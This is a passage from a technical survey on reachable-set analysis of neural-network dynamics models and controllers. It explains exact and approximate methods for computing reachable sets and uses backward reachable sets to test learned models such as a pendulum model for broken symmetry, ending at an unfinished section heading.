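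Forward sets work the same way, with the extra equation placed on the starting state. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) includes the control input in the graph, which then holds triples of state, control and next state. To find every state the system can reach in one step, one restricts the states and controls to the allowed ones and reads off the third entry. For a backward set, one restricts the next state to the target and reads off the first entry, which gives the states from which at least one allowed control moves the system into the target.

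### The pendulum again, 78 times faster

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on the damped pendulum from Vincent and Schwager's paper, again with a ReLU model of the same size. The target covered angles within 10° of zero and velocities up to 30 degrees per second, so it was larger than the target in the calculation that had returned only positive starting angles. They computed the backward sets for every horizon from one step to 50 in 0.891 seconds. Marching took 69.844 seconds for the 50-step horizon and gave the same sets.

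The hybrid zonotope method does not move from region to region, so it cannot miss regions in the way a faulty marching program can. Agreement between the two methods is therefore good evidence that both programs are right, which may matter more than the speed.

The hybrid zonotope method can also lose states, because its ReLU graph covers only preactivations between −α and β. If a state drives some unit outside that range, the equations have no solution and the state disappears from the set without warning. Zhang and colleagues set both bounds to 100 for the pendulum. If this method produces a lopsided set, the first thing to check is whether the bounds are wide enough.

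The timings also cover different tasks. Marching returns a list of polytopes that are ready to draw or measure. The 0.891 seconds covers only writing down matrices, from which one cannot directly read where the set lies or whether it is empty. The five-step set has 60 binary weights and therefore about 10^18 combinations of them, of which only 31 satisfy the equations. Those 31 correspond to the polytopes, and the 0.891 seconds does not include finding them.

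Testing whether the set is empty requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values such as −1 and 1. This can take exponential time in the worst case, although commercial solvers are often much faster. Zhang and colleagues timed the two stages separately on another example, a simple linear plant with a 15-unit network controller. Writing down five backward sets took 0.007 seconds. Checking that none of them overlapped the set of starting states took 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long.

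A symmetry test needs the slow stage. To check whether any negative starting angle reaches the target, the user intersects the backward set with the half-plane of negative angles and tests whether the intersection is empty. For 50 steps of the pendulum, this test is a mixed-integer program with 600 binary variables, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how long it takes to solve. Checking a single starting state needs no optimisation because the user can run the model from that state.

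### Fewer binary generators

The binary generators determine how hard these questions are to answer, so much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about using fewer of them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses one only for each unit whose preactivation can change sign. The CROWN algorithm first computes guaranteed bounds on every preactivation. If a unit's bounds are both positive or both negative, its graph over that range is a single straight line and needs no binary generator. Guaranteed bounds also remove the risk of choosing α or β too small.

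In that paper's example of two carts and their controller, the combined network has 12 hidden units, which makes 48 unit evaluations over four steps, but the exact forward set needed only nine binary generators for the network. The small starting box helped keep this number low. A backward calculation usually has to start from the whole region of interest, where many more units can switch, so the reduction is likely to be smaller.

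The method also handles networks with memory, whose next state depends on hidden values from earlier steps. It builds one set of pairs, each linking a starting state to the state at step t. Restricting the starting states gives a forward set, and restricting the states at step t gives a backward set.

Another option is to simplify the expression after building it. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) takes a ReLU network with two inputs and finds all inputs for which the output is at least 0.5, which is a one-step backward set. The first expression had 83 continuous generators, 20 binary generators and 71 equations. An existing method for removing redundant parts reduced these to 21, 5 and 14 without changing the set. This cut the number of combinations of binary weights to consider from about a million to 32.

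The same paper studies "sharp" hybrid zonotopes. Letting the binary weights of a sharp hybrid zonotope take any value between −1 and 1 gives exactly its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Linear programs can then find the set's exact extremes, such as the most negative and most positive starting angles, which are often enough to show that the set is lopsided. But the convex hull in this example needed 2,047 generators and 1,792 equations, even though the network had only two inputs.

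The exact methods in this section require the model to be piecewise affine. When a network controls a plant with nonlinear equations, the combined system is not piecewise affine, and *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm yet computes its backward sets directly. Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) compute inner approximations instead in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*. A learned ReLU model with a ReLU controller avoids the problem because together they form one larger ReLU network.

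Size remains the main obstacle, and some recent methods let the user give up exactness gradually. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) shrinks the network first and adds a bound on the resulting error. The method for recurrent networks lets the user cap the number of binary generators. For each unit beyond the cap, it replaces the unit's bent graph with a triangle that contains it, so the computed set becomes an outer approximation.

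## Approximate sets for larger models, and what they can prove about an error

Exact methods cannot handle models that have too many regions, use smooth activations such as tanh, or predict a rate of change in continuous time instead of a next state. The usual alternative is to compute bounds on the reachable set. These bounds can look wrong even when the model is right, so anyone using them to find errors has to know which conclusions they support.

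### Linear bounds on a ReLU unit

Suppose a unit's preactivation z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so the unit may be on or off. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, give three ways to describe its output, max(0, z):

- exactly, with a binary variable for whether the unit is on
- as a triangle, with 0 and z as lower bounds and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) as the upper bound
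- as a band between that upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), and a lower line αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1

CROWN, the method for bounding preactivations mentioned in the previous section, uses the band. It writes the network's output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units and replaces each unit with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the unit's weight is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until the bound depends only on the network's input. This takes a series of matrix multiplications, however many regions the network has.

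The two-slope network from the earlier sections shows how loose the result can be:

f(x) = 0.9·max(0, x) − 0.8·max(0, −x).

For x between −1 and 1, the upper lines of its two units are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, and the lower lines are αx and −αx. Combining them gives

−0.4 + (0.4 + 0.9α)x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.45 + (0.45 + 0.8α)x.

With α = 0, the computed range for the next state is −0.8 to 0.9, which is exact. With α = 1, it is −1.7 to 1.7, about twice as wide as the exact range. But α = 1 gives the better backward set, as a later example shows, so no single slope is always best.

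### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error everywhere in a given region. The equation of a pendulum, for example, contains sin θ. For angles within 0.5 radians of zero,

sin θ lies in θ − θ³/6 + [−0.0003, 0.0003].

To add or multiply Taylor models, a program does the arithmetic on the polynomials, bounds any terms above a chosen degree, and adds those bounds to the interval.

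Taylor models can also follow a differential equation through a short time step. For the equation dx/dt = −x, a step of 0.1 and starting states x0 between −1.1 and 1.1, the method works as follows:

1. **Find a polynomial.** Start with the constant x0, put it into the right-hand side of the equation and integrate. Doing this twice gives x0(1 − t + t²/2).
2. **Guess an error interval,** such as ±0.001.
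3. **Integrate once more,** with the interval included. The new error is within ±0.0003.
4. **Compare the two.** The new interval lies inside the guess, which proves that the true solution stays within the bounds. If it did not, the program would try a larger guess.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines this method with CROWN in a tool called DiffReach. A Taylor model with a linear polynomial is a pair of parallel lines, and CROWN's bounds take the same form when their slopes are equal. For example, with α = 0.5, both bounds on the two-slope network have slope 0.85, so f(x) lies in 0.85x + [−0.4, 0.45]. DiffReach always makes CROWN use the same slope for both bounds. A set can then pass through equations and networks in turn without being converted to a box in between. That conversion would discard the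 relationships between state variables.

DiffReach's sets also have a fixed memory layout, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. The calculation is differentiable, which makes the sets usable in training and planning.

### How bounds grow from step to step

Suppose a model turns the state by 45° about the origin at each step, roughly as a swinging pendulum's state circles its resting point. An upright square of starting states turns without growing. But if a program draws an upright box around the set after each step and continues from that box, the box widens by a factor of √2 per step. After ten steps it is 32 times too wide. Bounding the combined effect of all ten steps would avoid this, because ten turns of 45° bring the square back to an upright position at its original size.

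Chen and colleagues compared the recursive and one-shot approaches for networks. The recursive approach bounds one step and uses the result as the input to the next. The one-shot approach joins copies of the network, as in the previous section, and bounds the whole chain.

They proved that one-shot bounds are at least as tight for a large class of methods, including CROWN. These methods find the smallest and largest values of the final state subject to a separate constraint for each unit. The recursive version requires only that each intermediate state lie in the box from the step before, so it allows everything the one-shot version allows, plus some trajectories that no starting state can produce. The theorem does not cover methods that push linear bounds forward through the layers. For one of these, the one-shot bounds were looser on a ReLU model of a two-variable oscillator.

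In their main experiment, the system analyzed was itself a neural network, with four state variables and two hidden layers of 100 units. It predicted the motion of a cart balancing a pole, including the controller's effect. With the triangle description, one-shot bounds remained informative for 30 steps, while recursive bounds became far too wide within eight. Over those eight steps, one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds and recursive analysis took 3.1 seconds.

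DiffReach bounds one step at a time but carries the linear part of each bound forward. Shen and Chou tested it over ten steps on a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units and random weights. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than running CROWN on all the steps jointly, and its sets were slightly larger. Results may differ for trained networks.

Another test compared DiffReach's sets with sampled trajectories over increasingly long horizons. For a learned model of a quadrotor's position, the median ratio of the set's volume to the sampled volume rose from 1.32 to 1.89 as the horizon became five times longer. For a network controller acting on the quadrotor's known equations, it rose from 1.86 to 18.6, and the latter figure excludes runs in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio from 18.6 to 6.24. These results do not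 show that learned dynamics are easier to bound than learned controllers, because the dynamics model had only three state variables and the controlled quadrotor had 12.

The largest test had 72 state variables and simulated six quadrotors with spring-like forces pulling them towards the centre of the group. DiffReach bounded 100 steps in 0.198 seconds, compared with 0.140 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, its sets were on average 1.37 times the size of the range covered by 100,000 sampled trajectories. Samples can only underestimate the true range, so the sets exceed it by no more than this. Shen and Chou don't describe using a network for either the dynamics or the controller in this test. The result is good evidence that the method can handle 72 state variables, but a learned model of that size would add its own approximation error at every unit.

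The structure of the system also affects how tight the bounds are. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, again with no network described, the bounds on the hand's position were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the sampled range in the two directions. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 and increased the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

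### Smooth activations over wide sets

Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the point they are expanded around, and they can fail completely over a wide set. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is smooth for every real x but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −π and π.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which they fit over the whole interval. For the sigmoid between −4 and 4, the largest errors are:

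| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so the Taylor bounds are useless here, and raising the degree makes them worse.

Xie and Alanwar store the sets as polynomial zonotopes, which are like ordinary zonotopes except that the weights can multiply one another, so the sides can be curved. Every network in the paper is a controller or a classifier. On TORA, a standard benchmark in which a network controls a moving cart, their method could handle starting sets 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide as those the Taylor method could handle.

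The gain from using Chebyshev sets instead of Taylor sets appeared only when the sets were very wide. At the benchmark's published starting set, the two methods agreed to eight digits. At 82 times that width, the Taylor sets were at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev sets for the first five steps. The ratio was 2.2 at step eight and 3.6 at step nine, and the Taylor bounds failed at step ten.

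A learned dynamics model with sigmoid or tanh units contains the same functions, so it should benefit in the same way, but Xie and Alanwar did not test one. A ReLU model would not benefit. The new method made no difference on a ReLU controller and gave slightly wider bounds on individual ReLU layers.

### Backward sets from linear programs

Bounds on a network's output can also give an outer approximation of a backward set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) explains when this is more useful than a forward set, using the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex forward set has to cover both routes, and therefore also the obstacle between them. The obstacle's backward set can still contain none of the starting states, which proves that the robot is safe.

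For a network controller and a plant with known linear equations, Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, compute the set in three steps:

1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some allowed control leads to the target.
2. Use CROWN to find linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over that box.
3. For each state variable, use two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values from which some control between those bounds leads to the target.

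When the network models the dynamics, the first step can use the region of interest. The second step bounds the predicted next state, and the third keeps each state for which some value between the bounds lies in the target.

For the two-slope network with region −1 to 1 and target −0.1 to 0.1, a state x stays in the outer set if its lower bound is at most 0.1 and its upper bound is at least −0.1. With α = 0, every state in the region stays in the set, so the result is useless. With α = 1, the outer set is −0.44 to 0.385. Using this set as the new region makes the lines fit more closely and shrinks the set again. After five rounds, it is −0.129 to 0.114, close to the exact set of −0.125 to 0.111.

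Akinwande and colleagues extended this kind of refinement to nonlinear plants controlled by a network. In one of their benchmarks, which has six state variables, the network controls an aircraft's orientation. Over five backward steps, refinement made the outer set about 200 times smaller but increased the computing time from 1–2.5 minutes to 10–20 minutes.

### States that may reach the target and states that must

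With a disturbance, some states can reach the target but are not certain to. Suppose the next state is 0.85x + e, where e can be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, and the target is again −0.1 to 0.1. States within about 0.059 of zero reach the target for every e, and those within about 0.176 reach it for at least one e.

Akinwande and colleagues compute an outer approximation of the "may" set and an inner approximation of the "must" set. If a state lies outside the outer approximation, no disturbance can take it to the target, and if it lies inside the inner approximation, no disturbance can keep it away. An inner approximation of the may set and an outer approximation of the must set would prove less. A state outside the latter, for example, might still reach the target under some disturbances.

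We can treat the gap between two bounds on a network like a disturbance, as Rober and colleagues do for controllers. The outer set contains the states for which at least one value in the gap leads to the target, and the inner set contains those for which every value does. On the region from −0.1 to 0.1 with α = 0.5, the two-slope network's next state lies in 0.85x + [−0.04, 0.045]. This whole interval is inside the target when x is between −0.071 and 0.065, so these states form an inner set.

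In more dimensions, Akinwande and colleagues find inner sets by proposing a box and checking it. Their most successful method samples states from the outer set, keeps those that lead to the target, and fits a large box inside the convex hull of the kept states. The program then computes an outer forward set from the box to cover the states between the samples. If the target contains that set, every state in the box must reach the target. The method took two to three minutes on a car benchmark with four state variables and about 90 minutes on the aircraft benchmark.

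A long horizon can also be split between forward and backward analysis. If the forward outer set after the first part of the horizon lies inside the backward inner set for the remainder, every starting state reaches the target. For the car, splitting 50 steps into 47 forward and 3 backward was more than four times as fast as forward analysis alone, but splitting was slower on the aircraft benchmark.

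### What inner and outer sets prove

The table shows what inner and outer backward sets can prove about a model without disturbances.

| Claim about the model | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State x cannot reach the target | x is outside the outer set | x is outside the inner set |
| State x reaches the target | x is inside the inner set, or a simulation from x ends in the target | x is inside the outer set |
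| No state in a region reaches the target | The region does not overlap the outer set | Every simulation from the region misses the target |
| The model breaks a symmetry | A state is inside the inner set and its mirror image is outside the outer set | The outer set or the inner set is lopsided |

The last row follows from the definition of equivariance. If a model is symmetric and the target is its own mirror image, mirroring a trajectory that reaches the target gives another trajectory that reaches it. The exact backward set must therefore contain both a starting state and its mirror image, or neither. If it contains only one of the two for any starting state, the model is not symmetric.

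A lopsided outer set is not such an exception, because the method of computing it may have caused the imbalance. Consider the perfectly symmetric model

h(x) = 0.85·max(0, x) − 0.85·max(0, −x),

which equals 0.85x. A program is free to choose α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second. On the region from −1 to 1, the outer set is then −1 to 0.412, although the exact set is −0.118 to 0.118. The outer set suggests that the model works mainly from the negative side, which is false.

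The two-slope network is asymmetric, but its bounds alone do not prove it. The inner set is −0.071 to 0.065 and the refined outer set is −0.129 to 0.114. Both extend further on the negative side, as the true set does, but the mirror image of every state in the inner set is inside the outer set. Adding one simulation proves the asymmetry, because a start at −0.12 leads to −0.096, which is in the target, while its mirror image, 0.12, is outside the outer set.

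This suggests that we can search for asymmetry efficiently by running simulations from the mirror images of states that the outer set excludes. If any simulation ends in the target, the model is asymmetric. If none does, the model may still be asymmetric. Similarly, Xie and Alanwar's program returns "UNKNOWN" instead of "false" when a proof fails, because loose bounds can make a proof fail even when the claim is true.

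Two simulations would also be enough for a single pair of states, since a start at 0.12 leads to 0.108, just outside the target. Outer sets are needed when the claim covers a whole region, as the pendulum result does. An outer set that contains no negative angles proves that no negative starting angle leads to the target. One simulation from a positive angle into the target would then prove that the pendulum model is asymmetric, without the need for an exact set.

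## Testing for symmetry: the pendulum model that worked from one side only

A damped pendulum behaves the same way whether it is released from the left or the right. If it comes nearly to rest within five seconds of a release at 30° to the right, it does the same after a release at 30° to the left. An accurate model must have this symmetry too. We can use reachable sets to check this for every starting state at once, without knowing the equations of motion.

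### The test and its proof

The previous section used the fact that if a model and a target Y are both symmetric, every backward set B_T(Y) is symmetric too. The proof takes two steps for reflection through zero, where symmetry means that f(−x) = −f(x) for every state x and that −y is in Y whenever y is.

1. Mirroring the start mirrors the whole rollout. For one step, this is the assumption. If f^t(−x) = −f^t(x), then f^(t+1)(−x) = f(−f^t(x)) = −f^(t+1)(x), so it also holds for every longer rollout.
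2. Take any x in B_T(Y). Then f^T(x) is in Y, and so is −f^T(x). By step 1, −f^T(x) equals f^T(−x), so −x is in B_T(Y).

The test uses the contrapositive of this argument. If the target is symmetric but the model's exact backward reachable set is not, the model is not symmetric. The model is therefore wrong if the true system is symmetric.

Reflecting a pendulum reverses both its angle and its angular velocity, so the symmetry test should compare the reachable set with a copy rotated by a half-turn about the origin of the velocity-angle plot. A left-right flip reverses only the angle, so it would match a pendulum moving outwards from 30° with one moving inwards from -30°. Those motions differ, so a correct backward set can lean to one side and fail the comparison. Any box that limits the search must have the same half-turn symmetry.

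The argument also works for a whole group of transformations, such as all rotations of a robot on a flat floor. If f(Sx) = S f(x) for an invertible S, then for any target, symmetric or not,

B_T(SY) = S B_T(Y).

In words, transforming the target transforms the backward set in the same way. When SY = Y, the backward set is symmetric under S.

Maidens and Arcak (2018), in *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations*, prove a version of the symmetry result for systems with controls and disturbances. Their backward reachable set contains the states from which some control policy keeps the system inside a sequence of target sets under any allowed disturbance. Each symmetry acts on the state, control and disturbance together. The proof works backwards from the last target and requires the symmetry to map the set of allowed controls onto itself. The best control for a mirrored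 state is then the mirror image of the best control for the original. For a pendulum with a motor, the symmetry reverses the sign of the torque along with the angle. If the motor can push harder clockwise than anticlockwise, the condition on the controls fails, and an asymmetric reachable set is not evidence against the model.

For forward reachable sets, the corresponding condition is F_T(SX) = S F_T(X). *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (Sibai, Huriot and colleagues, 2024) states this for differential equations and adds that if an outer approximation contains the reachable set from X, its transformed copy contains the reachable set from SX. This allows a test that takes little computation, even for models too large for exact sets. We can compute an outer approximation of the forward reachable set from some starting states on the right, mirror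 it, and simulate the model from the mirrored starting states on the left. If even one simulation ends outside the mirrored set, that proves the model is asymmetric.

Both papers assume the symmetry and use it to save computation. Maidens and Arcak, for example, reduce a pursuit problem with two vehicles from six state variables to three. A program that takes this shortcut cannot test for symmetry, because it computes one side and copies it to the other.

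### What a symmetric set leaves open

Passing the test once proves little. Suppose the true system is g(x) = 0.5x and the model is

f(x) = 0.5·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x) = 0.5|x|.

The states that reach the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 in T steps run from −0.1 × 2^T to 0.1 × 2^T. This set is symmetric and equals the true set at every horizon, even though the model maps every negative state to a positive one.

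An off-centre target reveals the fault. In the model, states between 0.2 and 0.4 and between −0.4 and −0.2 lead to the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, but no states lead to the mirrored interval, −0.2 to −0.1. In a symmetric model, these two backward sets would be mirror images. A model that passed this test for every target would have to be symmetric, since the targets would include single points, but it is impossible to test every target.

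A symmetric model can also be wrong. If the true system is 0.9x, the model 0.95x passes every symmetry test.

### The pendulum experiment

Vincent and Schwager examined their 12-unit pendulum model over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, for starting angles within 90° of zero and velocities within 90° per second of zero. The model seemed to work at first. A rollout that started at rest at 30° moved towards the origin. The forward set lay inside the box of starting states, and they took this as an indication that trajectories in general approach the origin.

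They then computed the backward set of a small target around the resting position, with angles within 5° of zero and velocities within 2° per second of zero. Only starts with positive angles reached it. They point out that the starting angles would be symmetric about zero in the true dynamics, and suggest that such an analysis can reveal "undesirable modeling artifacts to inform retraining or control".

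Vincent and Schwager do not say what caused the asymmetry, and they report neither a retrained model nor a controller that allows for the fault. Their journal version has other examples, including a pendulum with a motor, but does not return to this one. The experiment shows that a backward set can reveal a systematic error that a forward set and a sample trajectory did not make obvious. It did not test whether finding the error helps anyone build a better model.

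The forward result was weak evidence from the start, because it shows only that the pendulum ends up somewhere in a box 180° wide. A model that brought every pendulum to rest at 8° would pass that check but miss the 5° target.

If the backward set really contains no state with an angle of zero or less, then it excludes the state with zero angle and zero velocity. The model must therefore predict that a pendulum hanging motionless will start to move, and that five seconds later its angle will be more than 5° from zero or its velocity more than 2° per second. A symmetric model cannot predict this, because f(−0) = −f(0) forces f(0) to be zero. Different slopes on the two sides cannot explain it either. The two-slope network from the earlier sections has lopsided backward sets, but they always contain zero because the network maps zero to zero.

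### How a small offset can empty one side

A one-variable example shows what such a push can do. Let the true system be g(x) = 0.9x and the model

f(x) = 0.9x + 0.02.

For states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the error of 0.02 is under 4% of the typical size of the next state. But it moves the equilibrium, the state that maps to itself, from 0 to 0.2. After T steps,

f^T(x) = 0.2 + 0.9^T (x − 0.2),

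so every rollout approaches 0.2. For the target from −0.1 to 0.1, solving for x gives the backward set

from 0.2 − 0.3/0.9^T to 0.2 − 0.1/0.9^T.

The table restricts the starting states to the region from −1 to 1.

| Steps | Model's backward set | True system's backward set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.133 to 0.089 | −0.111 to 0.111 |
| 5 | −0.308 to 0.031 | −0.169 to 0.169 |
| 7 | −0.427 to −0.009 | −0.209 to 0.209 |
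| 10 | −0.660 to −0.087 | −0.287 to 0.287 |
| 20 | −1 to −0.623 | −0.823 to 0.823 |
| 24 | empty | −1 to 1 |

From step 7 on, only negative starting states reach the target under the model. The model's new equilibrium lies outside the target, so at late steps a rollout is inside the target only while passing through on its way up. A rollout starting at −0.5, for example, is in the target from step 9 to step 18 and then leaves for good. By step 24, every rollout from the region is in the target under the true system, but none is under the model.

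The forward set shows the error only if someone checks its position. After 50 steps, the model has moved every state between −1 and 1 into the interval from 0.194 to 0.204. This interval is well inside the starting region, and the result looks like convergence to a point near zero.

This is an illustration and not a diagnosis of the pendulum model. A pendulum has two state variables and swings, which changes the picture. If a linear model has its equilibrium at x* instead of zero, and A is the matrix that carries displacements from x* forward by one step, the backward set of a target centred on zero has its own centre at

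x* − A^(−T) x*.

For a swinging system, A rotates the state around the equilibrium, so this centre circles x* as T grows. The backward set may therefore contain only positive angles at one horizon and only negative angles at another, so it helps to compute the set at several horizons. Other faults, such as a second equilibrium or rollouts that never settle, could leave one side empty. Solving for the model's equilibria would help distinguish these causes.

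### A measure of asymmetry

To compare models or horizons, we need a number. A natural choice is the volume of the mismatch between the backward set B and its mirror image SB, divided by the volume of B:

a(B) = vol(B Δ SB) / vol(B),

where B Δ SB contains the states that are in exactly one of the two sets. With two state variables, volume means area. Reflections and rotations do not change volume, so this is the same as

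a(B) = 2 · (1 − vol(B ∩ SB) / vol(B)).

The measure is 0 for a symmetric set and 2 for a set that does not overlap its mirror image. Half the measure is the fraction of successful starting states whose mirror images fail.

If the set is a list of polytopes, a program can intersect each polytope with the mirror image of every polytope and add up the volumes of the intersections. It can get a rough value by drawing random states from B, running the model from their mirror images and counting the failures.

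In the offset example, the measure is 4(1 − 0.9^T) until the set becomes one-sided. It is 0.4 after one step, 1.64 after five and 2 from step 7 on. For the two-slope network, it is 0.12 after one step and 1.06 after ten. Once the backward set is empty, the measure is undefined, and the finding is that the set is empty.

The measure depends on the target. If the target in the offset example runs from −0.3 to 0.3, it contains the misplaced equilibrium. The backward set then always contains zero, and the ten-step measure is 0.87 instead of 2. A wide target can hide a fault that a narrow one would reveal. This matters for the faster computation by Zhang and colleagues, whose pendulum target had 30 times the area of Vincent and Schwager's. They plotted only the five-step set and did not comment on its symmetry, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the one-sided result.

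### Why not check the network directly?

For a symmetric model, f(x) + f(−x) is zero everywhere. Checking this sum finds an asymmetry with much less computation than reachable sets require, since it takes two evaluations of the network per state and no geometry.

Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026), in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, define a general version, the equivariance defect, as the difference between a function and its average over the symmetry group. For reflection through zero, this equals half of f(x) + f(−x). They apply it to Hamiltonian neural networks (which learn a system's energy function) trained on motion in a rotationally symmetric potential.

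The direct check also reveals something about the size of the error. Write e(x) = f(x) − g(x) for the model's error. If the true system is symmetric, g(x) + g(−x) = 0, and so

f(x) + f(−x) = e(x) + e(−x).

The error must be at least half of this sum at one of the two states. In the offset example, the sum is 0.04 everywhere, and half of it is exactly the model's error, so we can find the error without knowing g. But an error with e(−x) = −e(x) cancels out, so 0.95x passes the test as a model of 0.9x. Symmetry tests that use reachable sets also miss such errors.

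For a small ReLU network, the direct check can be a proof. Giving x to one copy of the pendulum network and −x to another, then adding their outputs, produces a network with 24 hidden units and at most 289 regions. The sum is affine on each region, so its magnitude is largest at a corner of some region, and a program can find that maximum by listing the corners. This takes far less work than enumerating the 2,781 regions of the 50-step network.

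So the objection is right about detection: anyone who wants to know only whether a model is symmetric should check the network directly. What the direct check leaves open is whether the asymmetry matters after many steps. Compare the offset model with

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.02

as a model of a true system 0.5x. The direct check gives 0.04 at every state in both cases. But the equilibrium of the new model is at 0.04, inside the target, and from the fourth step on, every state between −1 and 1 reaches the target, as in the true system. An identical one-step defect is harmless in one model and ruins the predictions of the other.

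A bound can sometimes settle the matter without reachable sets. Let δ be the largest size of f(x) + f(−x), and L the largest factor by which f stretches distances. By the same argument as for one-step errors, a rollout from −x and the mirror image of the rollout from x differ after T steps by at most

δ(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)).

This is never more than 0.08 when L = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, which is small compared with the target. When L = 0.9, it approaches 0.4, twice the target's width.

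For a pendulum, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. A lightly damped one-metre pendulum released from rest at 1° is at about 0.95° after 0.1 seconds and moving at nearly 1° per second. In these units, L is at least 1.3, and the bound after 50 steps is more than a million times δ. Better units would reduce the bound, but the backward set gives the actual outcome for the target in question. It also identifies which starting states the model gets wrong, which is the information a controller needs.

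### Broken symmetry in other learned models

Several groups measured broken symmetries in learned models in 2026 by comparing predictions or rollouts with their transformed copies. They did not use reachable sets, so their results show how common the problem is but not how well the backward-set test works.

Morandi, Friedl and colleagues (2026) report the measurements closest to the pendulum's in *Morphological Symmetries of Deformable Objects*. They tested PhysTwin, which learns a model of a soft object from depth-camera videos of a person handling it. The model consists of particles joined by springs, so it isn't the kind of neural network that marching can analyze. Particles reconstructed from video have no exact mirror partners, so the researchers first built a symmetric set by mirroring some of them. They then mirrored the starting state and the hand's motion, ran the model, and compared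 the result with the mirror image of the original run. As a baseline, they did the same with Newton, a conventional physics simulator. The table gives root-mean-square differences over whole rollouts.

| Model | Task | Position (mm) | Velocity (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysTwin | Pushing a puppet | 18.4 | 52.8 |
| PhysTwin | Shrinking a rope | 15.2 | 59.9 |
| PhysTwin | Lifting a cloth | 34.5 | 50.6 |
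| Newton | Lifting a rope | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Newton | Lifting a cloth | 0.93 | 2.3 |
| Newton | Folding a cloth | 13.9 | 26.1 |

PhysTwin's error for lifting a cloth was 37 times Newton's, although the cloths and the ways of lifting them differed. Morandi and colleagues attribute PhysTwin's errors to the fitting, which gave the two halves of an object different physical parameters.

The equations and the mesh were symmetric, so Newton's folding error came only from numerical approximations in the solver. Contact and friction amplified the error to more than a centimetre. A user who takes a simulator as the true system should measure the simulator's own asymmetry before attributing an asymmetry to the learned model.

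In a further experiment, a policy rather than a dynamics model also worked from one side only. A robot learned to fold a T-shirt from 12 demonstrations. With an ordinary network as its policy, it succeeded in all ten trials in the demonstrated scene and in none of the ten in the mirrored scene.

Uneven training data are one likely source of such faults. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks on motions within a limited range of orientations and tested them on rotated copies of the same test set. At the worst unseen orientation, an ordinary network's error was 12.7 times its error at the familiar orientations in a two-dimensional task, 17.2 times in a three-dimensional one, and 11 times on recorded movements of a real robot arm. The ordinary network's departure from symmetry also grew steadily with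 rollout length. A network with the symmetry built in had the same error at every orientation, but in the three-dimensional task that error was still 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

Even models designed to be symmetric may be only approximately symmetric in practice. In 14 checks, *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) found that transforming a trajectory changed the size of the rollout error by a median of 1.1% and at most 4.1%. In a synthetic test with rotated point clouds, an ordinary network's rollout error rose by a factor of up to 5.7.

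Chemists face the same problem with interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. A simulation uses the forces to move the atoms. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) devised 14 tests that compare a potential with exact physical requirements instead of reference data. In one, they rotate a cluster of atoms and check that the forces rotate with it.

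Another of their tests, whose design is worth copying, uses a crystal in which mirror symmetry alone forbids one component of the stress, while a rotation is enough to forbid two others. If only the first of these three components is nonzero, the model breaks the mirror symmetry and respects the rotation. In a long simulation, the forbidden stress slowly pushes the crystal's angles away from their correct values, much as the offset of 0.02 moves every rollout away from zero.

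Sixty-four pretrained potentials had comparable reported accuracy, but their scores on the full set of tests spanned two orders of magnitude. During further training, one potential's errors on reference data fell while its energy surface got worse, until simulations with it failed.

Other chemists are less worried. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that potentials without built-in symmetry can often run molecular simulations with minimal downsides. It also notes that calculations of crystal vibrations often assume exact symmetry, so the same defect can be negligible for one purpose and serious for another. To compute a backward set, the user has to choose a target and a horizon, which makes the purpose explicit.

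### When the real system is lopsided

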